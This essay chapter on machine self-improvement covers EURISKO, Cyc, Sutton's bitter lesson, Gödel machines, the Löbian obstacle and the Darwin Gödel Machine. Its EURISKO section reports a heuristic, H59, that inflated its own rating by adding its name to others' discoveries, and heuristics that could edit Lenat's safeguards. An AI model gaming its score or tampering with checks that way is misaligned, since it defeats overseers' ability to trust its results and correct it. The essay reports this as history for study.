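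Lenat's next step was to let the heuristics work on heuristics. He conceived a new program for this, EURISKO, in 1976 and spent about six years on it. His early attempts failed repeatedly. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, and either could be more than a page of Lisp, so a random change nearly always broke it. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that he got round this by dividing each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots. One slot might hold a quick test of whether the heuristic was relevant, and another instructions for printing the result. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and changes began to produce useful heuristics.

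A heuristic now had the same format as any other concept, so EURISKO could modify one as it would modify a set or a number. In one case it worked like this:

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, and EURISKO put this on its agenda.
2. The quick relevance test in H12 required several conditions to hold at once. EURISKO made a copy in which any one of them was enough, by changing "and" to "or".
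3. The copy passed its quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to change "and" to "or" in the "if" part of a heuristic. Another was never to generalise the slot that held the quick test.
5. Most of these were likely to be wrong or too sweeping, so the program gave each of them only some chance of being followed and kept records of how it did. It eventually kept the first and a variant of one other.

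EURISKO could also improve its own code a little. Lisp has a fast test for whether two names refer to the same object and a slower one for whether two objects have the same contents. EURISKO found that the fast test was a special case of the slow one and tried running the fast one first. This saved time, to Lenat's surprise, and revealed a bug in the version of Lisp he was using. Most of EURISKO's other edits of this kind were useless or harmful. Lenat had also hoped it would rewrite the code controlling its overall behaviour, but every attempt produced bugs.

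EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, so there were about 10^50 possible designs for a single ship. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. One rule was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it. After 1,300 hours of computing, the program had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small weapons.

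EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. Its opponents typically destroyed about 15 of its ships in the first exchange but lost five of their own 20, and could not catch up. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

EURISKO found loopholes in the rules, and Lenat did not claim that it had learned about naval warfare. For example, when a ship's crew took a hit, the rules cut its size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat also intervened after every 12 hours or so of running time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The tournament results were public, but the account of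 how the program reached them comes from Lenat.

EURISKO's results in other fields varied. In chip design, it found a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours, considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, but it discovered no powerful heuristics specific to mathematics.

EURISKO also found ways to cheat. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he added, so he had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the machine had written, but the problem ended when EURISKO happened to delete that one early on.

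Lenat was optimistic about EURISKO in 1983 and planned more work on chips. He even thought its lack of common sense had helped in the war game, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. But in *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote that decades of work on learning and automatic programming, including Lenat's, had convinced them that such systems had trouble scaling up without a large stock of knowledge about the world. EURISKO offers some support for this, since it learned little about its human users, which Lenat put down to its having no deep model of their psychology. He never gave EURISKO that knowledge to see whether it kept improving, which would have settled the matter.

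### Cyc

Lenat set out to supply the knowledge by hand. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies formed in response to Japan. The plan was to write down what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, for example that nobody can be in two places at once, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

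Lenat expected adding knowledge to Cyc to get easier. If Cyc already had a similar concept, an editor could copy it and change what differed, and Cyc might suggest some of the changes by analogy. For instance, given a comparison between medicine and war, it could use a rule about infiltrating an enemy army to propose one about infiltrating an infection. With enough knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading. Lenat expected this to begin in the mid-1990s, though he later wrote that he had known from the start that success was unlikely.

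By 1995 his team had spent 100 person-years entering about a million statements that used roughly 100,000 concepts, or about 40 statements per person per working day. Many of the statements had exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in the dark, and they usually can't see each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. The team therefore attached each statement to one or more contexts in which it held, such as a wedding or a camping trip, and had to keep creating new ones, which was the sort of regress Dreyfus had predicted.

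Sources disagree about the cost of Cyc. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. This doesn't fit Lenat's own figure of a century's work for one person, which 400 people would have finished in three months. MCC employed about 400 people in total, so Haigh's numbers may describe the whole consortium. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Tsai (2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu's estimate that the project had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years by the time it had about 30 million assertions. That works out at $100,000 per person-year, which is more plausible.

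Haigh also reports that Lenat expected to need about 2,000 person-years of work before Cyc could learn for itself. The project eventually put in that much, if Liu's figure is right, but Cyc never began to learn for itself. A private company, Cycorp, took over Cyc in the mid-1990s. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reported that Lenat and 54 employees were selling services to pay for further work on the knowledge base.

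Cyc had some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) includes the company's account of a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc found. An organisation chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. But to prepare Cyc for a new customer, staff still interviewed experts and entered what they learned, much as knowledge engineers had in the 1980s.

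Liu concludes that the Cyc project failed. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends its aim, arguing that machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it. But he doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for a language model.

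## What the AI winters do and do not show about design and learning

The record of hand-built AI suggests a simple argument against machines that design better machines:

1. People spent decades trying to design intelligence, and they failed.
2. Other people then succeeded by training it.
3. So designing intelligence doesn't work, whoever tries it.
4. An AI that set out to build a more intelligent AI would be trying to design intelligence.
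5. So it would fail too.

"Design" changes meaning partway through this argument. The people who failed were writing out what a mind contains, as Lenat's team did with Cyc. An AI could try that too, or it could choose its successor's architecture, data and training, as the people who succeeded did. So the argument applies, at most, to an AI that writes its successor's contents by hand. Even that AI might do better than people did if hand-building failed for reasons that applied only to people, or only to the computers of the time.

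### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best historical support for the argument comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that over 70 years of AI research, search and learning, two general methods that can use more and more computation, had outperformed methods built on human knowledge.

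Sutton thought researchers kept making the same mistake of building what they know into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but after a while the program stops improving and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. Then another program overtakes it by using search or learning on a far larger scale. Sutton blamed researchers for working as if the supply of computation were fixed. If it were, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

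In chess, many researchers tried to capture what good players understand, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and very deep search. About 20 years later, programs beat top Go players by combining search with learning from self-play. In vision, programmers wrote detectors for edges and other features they thought important, but later networks that learned their own features did much better.

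Sutton's remaining case is speech recognition. In a competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to programs that relied on statistics. A group at IBM took the statistical approach further, according to Communications of the ACM. If a sound could be "to", "two" or "too", the group's program guessed from how often each word followed the previous one in a large collection of English text. Much of that text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but processing one sentence took a mainframe all night. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could take continuous dictation using the same basic approach.

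Not all of Sutton's four cases set training against design. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied little on learning, and people wrote most of the formula it used to judge positions, so hand-building does not always fail. Sutton's contrast is between methods that keep improving as computers get faster and methods that don't. He also picked the cases himself, and all four are tasks where success is easy to measure.

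Sutton advised researchers to leave facts about the world out of their programs and build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can discover such facts. This is advice about what to design. One could extend his lesson by arguing that hand-designed training methods will lose in turn to ones that a computer finds by search, as Clune expects. But that would leave more of the design to machines, and it hasn't happened yet with the leading language models.

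### What people still design in trained systems

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still supplying a great deal of ingenuity, but in a different place, and that Sutton wasn't counting it.

Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, which became the standard tool for labelling photographs. Suppose a picture has 100 by 100 pixels and the next layer of the network has the same number of units. If every unit had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 100 million weights, and the network would have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of the picture. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of perhaps nine weights over the whole picture, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. People knew that an object stays the same when it moves,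 and they built that knowledge into the network. Brooks thought that making the network learn this would be pedantic and would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

Today's systems contain several other ideas that people worked out:

| Part of the system | What people designed | What they left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation | A way to trace an error back through the layers and correct every weight | The values of the weights |
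| Convolution | One small set of weights that scans the whole picture | Which patterns to look for |
| Attention | A way for each word to draw information from other words | Which words matter to which |
| Objective | The score to improve, such as accuracy in predicting the next word | How to get a good score |
| Data selection | Which text or pictures to include | What to learn from them |

Attention, for example, would help with Lenat's problem of the two kinds of pen. In "The pigs had escaped, so the pen was empty", the network can give "pigs" a large weight when it processes "pen", and so treat the pen as an enclosure. People designed this calculation, but the network learns in training that pigs live in pens.

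Sutton had listed convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks keep. He and Brooks therefore agree that people build something into these networks, but disagree about how much it matters. Convolution is hard to classify because it is both a general method and a piece of knowledge about pictures, though it is a single piece compared with the millions that Cyc's staff entered.

Brooks went too far when he said that labelling training pictures builds in knowledge just as much as programming it directly does. A person who labels a photograph "stop sign" has to recognise a stop sign but doesn't have to explain how. Labels can therefore pass on the kind of skill that Dreyfus thought nobody could write down.

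Brooks also thought the growing cost of training was unsustainable and slower progress in chips would make the problem worse. He was right that training the largest networks would become too expensive for universities, but the cost hasn't stopped companies from training them so far. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, mostly because companies have spent more on hardware.

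### Sutton on language models

Language models make it harder to say how much human knowledge a trained system contains. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have tended to lose to those relying on computation. She also asks whose knowledge is involved. AI companies don't have to write a rule about half a lump of peanut butter, but their models learn from a vast amount of text by people who knew about such things.

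Sutton made a similar point in September 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to run short of text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. He called them both an example and a counterexample of his lesson in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

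Sutton has also rejected the idea that his lesson makes clever design unnecessary. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they improve with more computation. He added that built-in knowledge and learning don't have to conflict, though in practice researchers attached to one have tended to neglect the other. Patel reads the essay in much the same way, writing in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that it recommends techniques that use computation well, rather than simply using as much as possible.

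Sutton is now designing such a system himself. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning while people use them. Ordinary networks that learn this way often lose old skills as they gain new ones, and can eventually lose the ability to learn. One of Sutton's remedies is to keep adding units with random weights for as long as the network runs, and let training determine which are useful. He told the MIT audience that the core architecture of an AI might one day fit into about five pages of code. That would be far smaller than Cyc, but someone would still have to design it.

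He doesn't think the designer has to be human. He told Patel that people are now designing AIs and that those AIs will design others. He therefore rejects the conclusion of the argument against machine designers, even though his history is the best support for that argument.

### Why hand-building stalled

The winters are poor evidence about what is possible, because some of the funding cuts had political causes, such as Congress's worries about military influence on universities. Hand-built AI suffered most from such cuts partly because it was getting most of the money. The technical failures are better evidence. For instance, SHRDLU never worked outside its simulated world of blocks, and expert systems failed on cases their builders hadn't foreseen.

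Some of those failures may have come from a shortage of labour, since writing and maintaining rules took so much of it. That shortage might not limit an AI system. Liu estimates that Cyc took roughly 2,000 person-years to reach 30 million statements, which is 4 million hours at 2,000 working hours a year. Ten thousand copies of an AI system working at human speed, day and night, would do that work in 400 hours, or about 17 days.

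Patel put a version of this to Sutton. He suggested that hand-crafted solutions lose because the supply of human researchers grows much more slowly than the supply of computation. Once AI systems can do research, he argued, the number of researchers will grow as fast as computation, so hand-building might become worthwhile. Sutton replied that if such systems already existed, the problem of making intelligence would be solved, and that if they weren't superhuman, the knowledge they put into a program wouldn't be either. He added that AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by giving up human knowledge. But when Patel pressed him, he said his lesson was only an observation about 70 years of history and might not hold for the next 70.

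Sutton's first reply is strong for common sense. An AI that could write Cyc's statements would already have the common sense that Lenat wanted to give a machine, and would probably have learned it in training. Writing the statements out might still be useful, because people could inspect them and check them for contradictions, but it is less clear that doing so would produce a more capable system.

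More labour would also leave some old problems unsolved. Rules would still have exceptions, and large sets of rules would still interact in ways that are hard to foresee. A trained AI might be no better than a human expert at explaining how it does things. A machine could probably take hand-building further than people did, but the same 10,000 copies could work on better training methods instead, so hand-building should be judged against what they could achieve that way.

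### Trained systems disappointed people too

Chalmers noted that neural networks and evolutionary methods had also disappointed. In the early 1980s, when neural networks were out of favour, someone could have argued that people had tried to train intelligence and failed, so no machine would ever manage to. Elaine Rich came close to saying this in her textbook.

According to Communications of the ACM, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite some interest in the 1990s after back-propagation became widely known. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 one of its systems went into commercial cheque-reading machines, but most tasks needed more data and faster computers than anyone had. Methods that imitated evolution also had a boom. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs copied themselves with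 occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Ray saw patterns like those in living populations, but the wider field of artificial life soon lost momentum.

Training started to succeed once computers had become much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, a dollar bought about 7 million times as much computation in 2012, when AlexNet appeared, as in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report. It bought about 25,000 times as much as in 1987, when the expert-systems boom was ending. So the history is mostly a comparison of hand-building on slow computers with training on fast ones, not of the two methods under equal conditions.

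Better hardware would not have made every method succeed, though. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a robot with ten possible actions could plan fewer than seven steps further ahead on a computer 7 million times as fast. Neural networks gained far more from the same improvement, which supports Sutton's view that what matters about a method is how well it uses extra computation. Anyone who judged neural networks by what they could do in 1983 was therefore bound to underrate them.

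### How much progress came from better algorithms

The usual estimates suggest that better algorithms, as well as scale, have contributed substantially to AI progress since 2012, so a designer of training could have contributed substantially too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and gives an estimate of two to six times a year for the gain from better algorithms.

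Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned the usual interpretation of such numbers. They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the changes responsible, they trained small networks with and without particular improvements. Most of these raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the move to the 2017 transformer architecture, together raised it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

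Most of the missing gain, they argued, appears only at large scale. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A little algebra explains why this gap matters so much. Suppose that, as compute *C* grows, the transformer's error (above some minimum that no model can beat) falls in proportion to *C*^−*a*, and the LSTM's falls in proportion to *C*^−*b*. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM then needs compute proportional to *C*^(*a*/*b*). The transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to

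*C*^(*a*/*b* − 1),

which keeps growing if *a* is larger than *b*. If *a* were 20 per cent larger, for instance, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by about 16.

Gundlach and colleagues used their own measurements, along with some results from other research, to estimate the gains at the scale of models from 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
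| A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3.7 times |
| The other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The combined gain falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many smaller improvements might explain the gap.

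These extrapolations are long, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. A small error in the measured slopes would change the figure of 352 considerably, and somebody might still find settings that make LSTMs work better at scale. Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on data selection.

If they are roughly right, nobody can neatly divide the credit between algorithms and scale. The transformer was very valuable only because companies trained large models, and it was part of the reason large models were worth training. Even the rate of progress depends on which design is the baseline. One recent design, the mixture of experts, runs only part of the network for each word. Its advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year as developers use more compute, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer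 stays at about a factor of two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the causation may also be reversed. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they kept building larger models and needed such methods. If compute had stopped growing, they would have had reason to look for different ones. We therefore can't tell from the record how much progress better design would have produced with a fixed amount of compute.

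In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) find a larger role for scale. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute. The top-scoring model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

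This doesn't show that design matters little, because the transformer was already standard by October 2022 and the study therefore can't measure the effect of the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. The study also counts only training compute, leaving out the compute a model uses to reason about a question before it answers. Design made more difference outside the best models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

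### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Anyone designing a training process also needs some idea of what it will produce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual cost of training a large model in the tens of millions of dollars, so developers try to predict the results from smaller models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent from small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. If this is common, small models may be a poor guide to what a successor can do.

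These researchers called such abilities emergent, a word that has caused some confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other studies use it for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train a model to have. Few people doubt that language models have such abilities, but there is dispute about whether they arrive suddenly.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that the jumps often come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that a model has to give a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of success is the same for each digit, and one digit doesn't affect another, then:

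| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 70 per cent still appears unable to do the task, so further steady improvement looks like a breakthrough. Researchers can avoid this by giving partial credit or measuring the probability the model assigns to the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that mixing easy and hard questions in one score can also create a false jump.

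Some jumps still appear after these checks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues in which certain abilities appeared only after a model's error at predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the researchers used continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in a small model's training. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported cases.

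If abilities appear suddenly, a designer would have to train large models to find out what they could do, which would make design more expensive but not impossible. Plant breeders also had to grow a crop to see how it turned out. Gundlach and colleagues raise the related problem that an important improvement can look minor at small scale. Someone who tried the transformer only on tiny networks would have missed most of its advantage.

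### The lesson the history supports

People who designed ways for computers to learn open-ended tasks eventually got better results than people who tried to write out the necessary knowledge with the staff and computers they had. That is a good reason for an AI system to design its successor's training, and to be wary of writing the successor's knowledge by hand even if it has plenty of labour available.

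The same history gives no reason to think that a machine can't design the training, since nearly all the designers were human and the ones who worked on training succeeded. It does suggest that the work is hard. Researchers had been training networks for about 60 years before they devised the transformer, and most of the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute.

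## How a machine can tell that a change is an improvement

Many changes that seem likely to improve an AI system make it worse, so the designer of a successor needs a way to find out which ones work. An evaluation signal is the score or judgement that a search or training process uses to determine whether a change helped. For AlphaZero, the signal was the results of its games, and for Hillis's sorting programs, it was whether they put a list in order. A machine without such a signal could still produce new versions of itself, but it would have no basis for choosing among them.

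A machine has two main ways to tell whether a change is an improvement. It can prove that the change will help before making it, or it can make the change and test the result.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known proposal for relying on proof comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. The machine works like this:

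1. People write an initial program with two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other part searches for proofs.
2. They give the proof searcher a set of axioms. These describe the computer's hardware, the cost of each action, whatever people know about the environment, and the initial program itself.
3. They also write down a utility function, which defines success. A typical choice is the total reward *r* that the machine can expect from the present moment *t* until the end of its life at *T*: *u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].
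4. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each one can propose a rewrite and try to prove something about it. The instructions for extending a proof don't allow an invalid step.
5. The searcher looks for a proof that making the rewrite at a certain moment gives higher utility than carrying on with the present program.
6. If it finds one before that moment has passed, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

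In the step 5 comparison, carrying on with the present program includes continuing the search, so the machine has to prove that this rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite it makes is the best available in that sense, as long as the axioms are consistent. The proof also has to take later rewrites into account, because a rewrite that spoiled them would lower the machine's expected reward.

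Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that wants to avoid hunger. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home and thinking about it.

A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. This rule would solve the problem of Salib's paper-clip machine, but it requires the old machine's goals to be written as a formula, which nobody can yet do for a trained system.

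### Why useful changes are rarely provable

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine may therefore have to ignore some real improvements. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Schmidhuber replies that such results concern infinite ranges of cases, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events. He is right that the results don't rule out proofs of particular improvements. For instance, a machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the moment it takes.

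Time is a more serious obstacle. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and longer programs get less of it. In a language with ten instructions, each 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10^20 of the time. On a computer that runs a billion steps a second, that program would advance one step roughly every 3,000 years. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof that the replacement helps.

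The axioms also have to describe the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent of this kind has to assume how likely different environments are. The agent's proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than ordinary statistical estimates. The problem is harder for a neural network, because whether a new mixture of training text will produce a more capable model depends on countless facts about the text that nobody knows how to state as axioms.

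People often adopt changes without proof that they are useful. Nobody had proved that the transformer would beat the LSTM when researchers trained both and compared them. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much about it either.

### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Proof is also difficult to use when the successor itself relies on proof. Suppose a machine wants to build a successor that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first machine can't foresee every action, so it has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine faces the same issue when it considers rewriting its own code. If the successor uses the same axioms and rules, the first machine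 has to prove that its own kind of reasoning is reliable.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits what a machine can prove about its own reliability. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if a formal system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", it can also prove *X*. Suppose such a system could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove "if '1 = 2' is provable, then 1 = 2", and so, by Löb's theorem, it could prove that 1 = 2. A system that can prove its own reliability is therefore inconsistent, which makes its proofs worthless.

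A machine can sometimes verify the reasoning of a successor that uses weaker axioms. But that successor's own successor would need still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes this difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, in its account of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on chains of agents that build one another. The obstacle is a version, for reasoning, of the old worry that machines can only make machines simpler than themselves.

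Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The usual rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief become inconsistent in agents that can reason about themselves, so *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) replaces them with two systems that avoid the contradiction. A machine could also settle for a high probability that its successor reasons well. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes earlier work on this idea as a partial way out.

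An employer can choose a good accountant by looking at their past work, even though nobody can prove that human reasoning is sound. The Löbian obstacle limits how certain a machine can be about its successor, but the successor may still be more capable without that certainty.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but judges each change by tests instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice whether a change to a modern AI system will help. Even a new tool for running tests might help one language model and confuse another.

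The system begins with one coding agent, a language model inside a simple scaffold. The scaffold has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second language model reads the record of one of the parent's failures and suggests a general improvement.
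3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

In step 1, the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

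where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solved 50 per cent of its tasks and has four offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solved only 30 per cent but has no offspring gets 0.12. The system is therefore slightly more likely to try the weaker agent, because nobody knows yet what it might lead to.

The team ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems, up from 20 per cent for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents became able to view part of a file, replace a single passage, and choose the best of several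 attempts at a problem.

The language model's weights stayed fixed, so all the improvement was in the scaffold. The team says such a system could in principle rewrite its own training program, but left this for later because training a model is expensive. Some of the gains carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems in the best scaffold for that benchmark, compared with 19 per cent in the original scaffold. But the best Polyglot scaffold raised the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

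The team also tried removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| No archive: each new agent comes from the latest one | 23% | 14% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

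The fourth row is the most relevant to RSI. In that version, an agent that never improved made all the changes, yet the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 30, so up to 11 points may have come from agents becoming better at improving agents. About 51 per cent of the agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made all the changes, which also suggests that agents became better at this. The comparison is similar to Chen and colleagues' swap test, but the full run cost more than twice as much. The team ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with similar results, but reports only one score for each reduced version.

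Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself, because that is a coding task too. This is a small version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, with programming in place of intelligence. Their results over 80 rounds fit the assumption but don't show whether the gains would continue.

The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, lets the program edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

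Testing catches differences that are hard to predict from the idea behind a change. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, point out that two agents in the SWE-bench run tried to add more precise editing. One scored 23.3 per cent and the other 40.5 per cent. However, systems that search for higher scores sometimes find ways to raise the score without doing the task, as EURISKO did.

### Choosing the best by luck

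Tests can also mislead because scores vary by chance. Suppose a machine tries 100 changes and none of them makes any difference. Each of the resulting variants has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 500 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. Most of the variants will score between 48 and 52 per cent. But the machine keeps the one with the highest score, and the highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will therefore look about 5.6 points better than it is. A machine that trusted the result would adopt a useless change and build on it.

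Fewer tasks make the problem worse:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | Apparent gain of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 17.7 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |

These figures are calculated as if every task were a coin toss. In practice, some tasks are so easy or so hard that all the variants get the same result, which leaves less room for luck.

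The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks, because its luck won't carry over. The best Polyglot agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which nobody had picked for its score, got 14 per cent on the small set and 14.2 per cent on the full one. Selection by luck would produce this pattern, although the winner's changes may also have suited those 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the winner still scored more than twice as high as the starting agent, so most of the improvement was real.

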